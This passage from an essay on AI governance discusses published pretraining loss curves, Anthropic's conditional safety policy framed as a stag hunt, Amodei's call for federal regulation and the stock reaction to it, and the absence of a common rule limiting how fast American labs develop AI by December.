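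OpenAI and Anthropic laid some of the groundwork for a common rule by publishing their pretraining loss curves, which a regulator could use to see whether either lab was speeding up. Anthropic presented its curve as a way to help measure progress for pacing AI development. Its policy of taking the strictest precautions only alongside other developers is also consistent with a stag hunt, in which a company will cooperate if it expects the others to.

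On November 30 Amodei published another essay, this time advocating significant federal regulation of AI. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply the same day. In September, AI stocks had fallen after calls for a slowdown. Investors may have decided that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors, as Doctorow would expect, or they may have been reacting to something else.

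By early December, no common rule limited how fast the American labs could develop AI. A federal law could set a limit for every lab at once, with inspectors to check it and penalties for breaking it, which the labs' statements and the Accord had not done. It would also spare the labs from negotiating the limit with one another under the threat of an antitrust suit.
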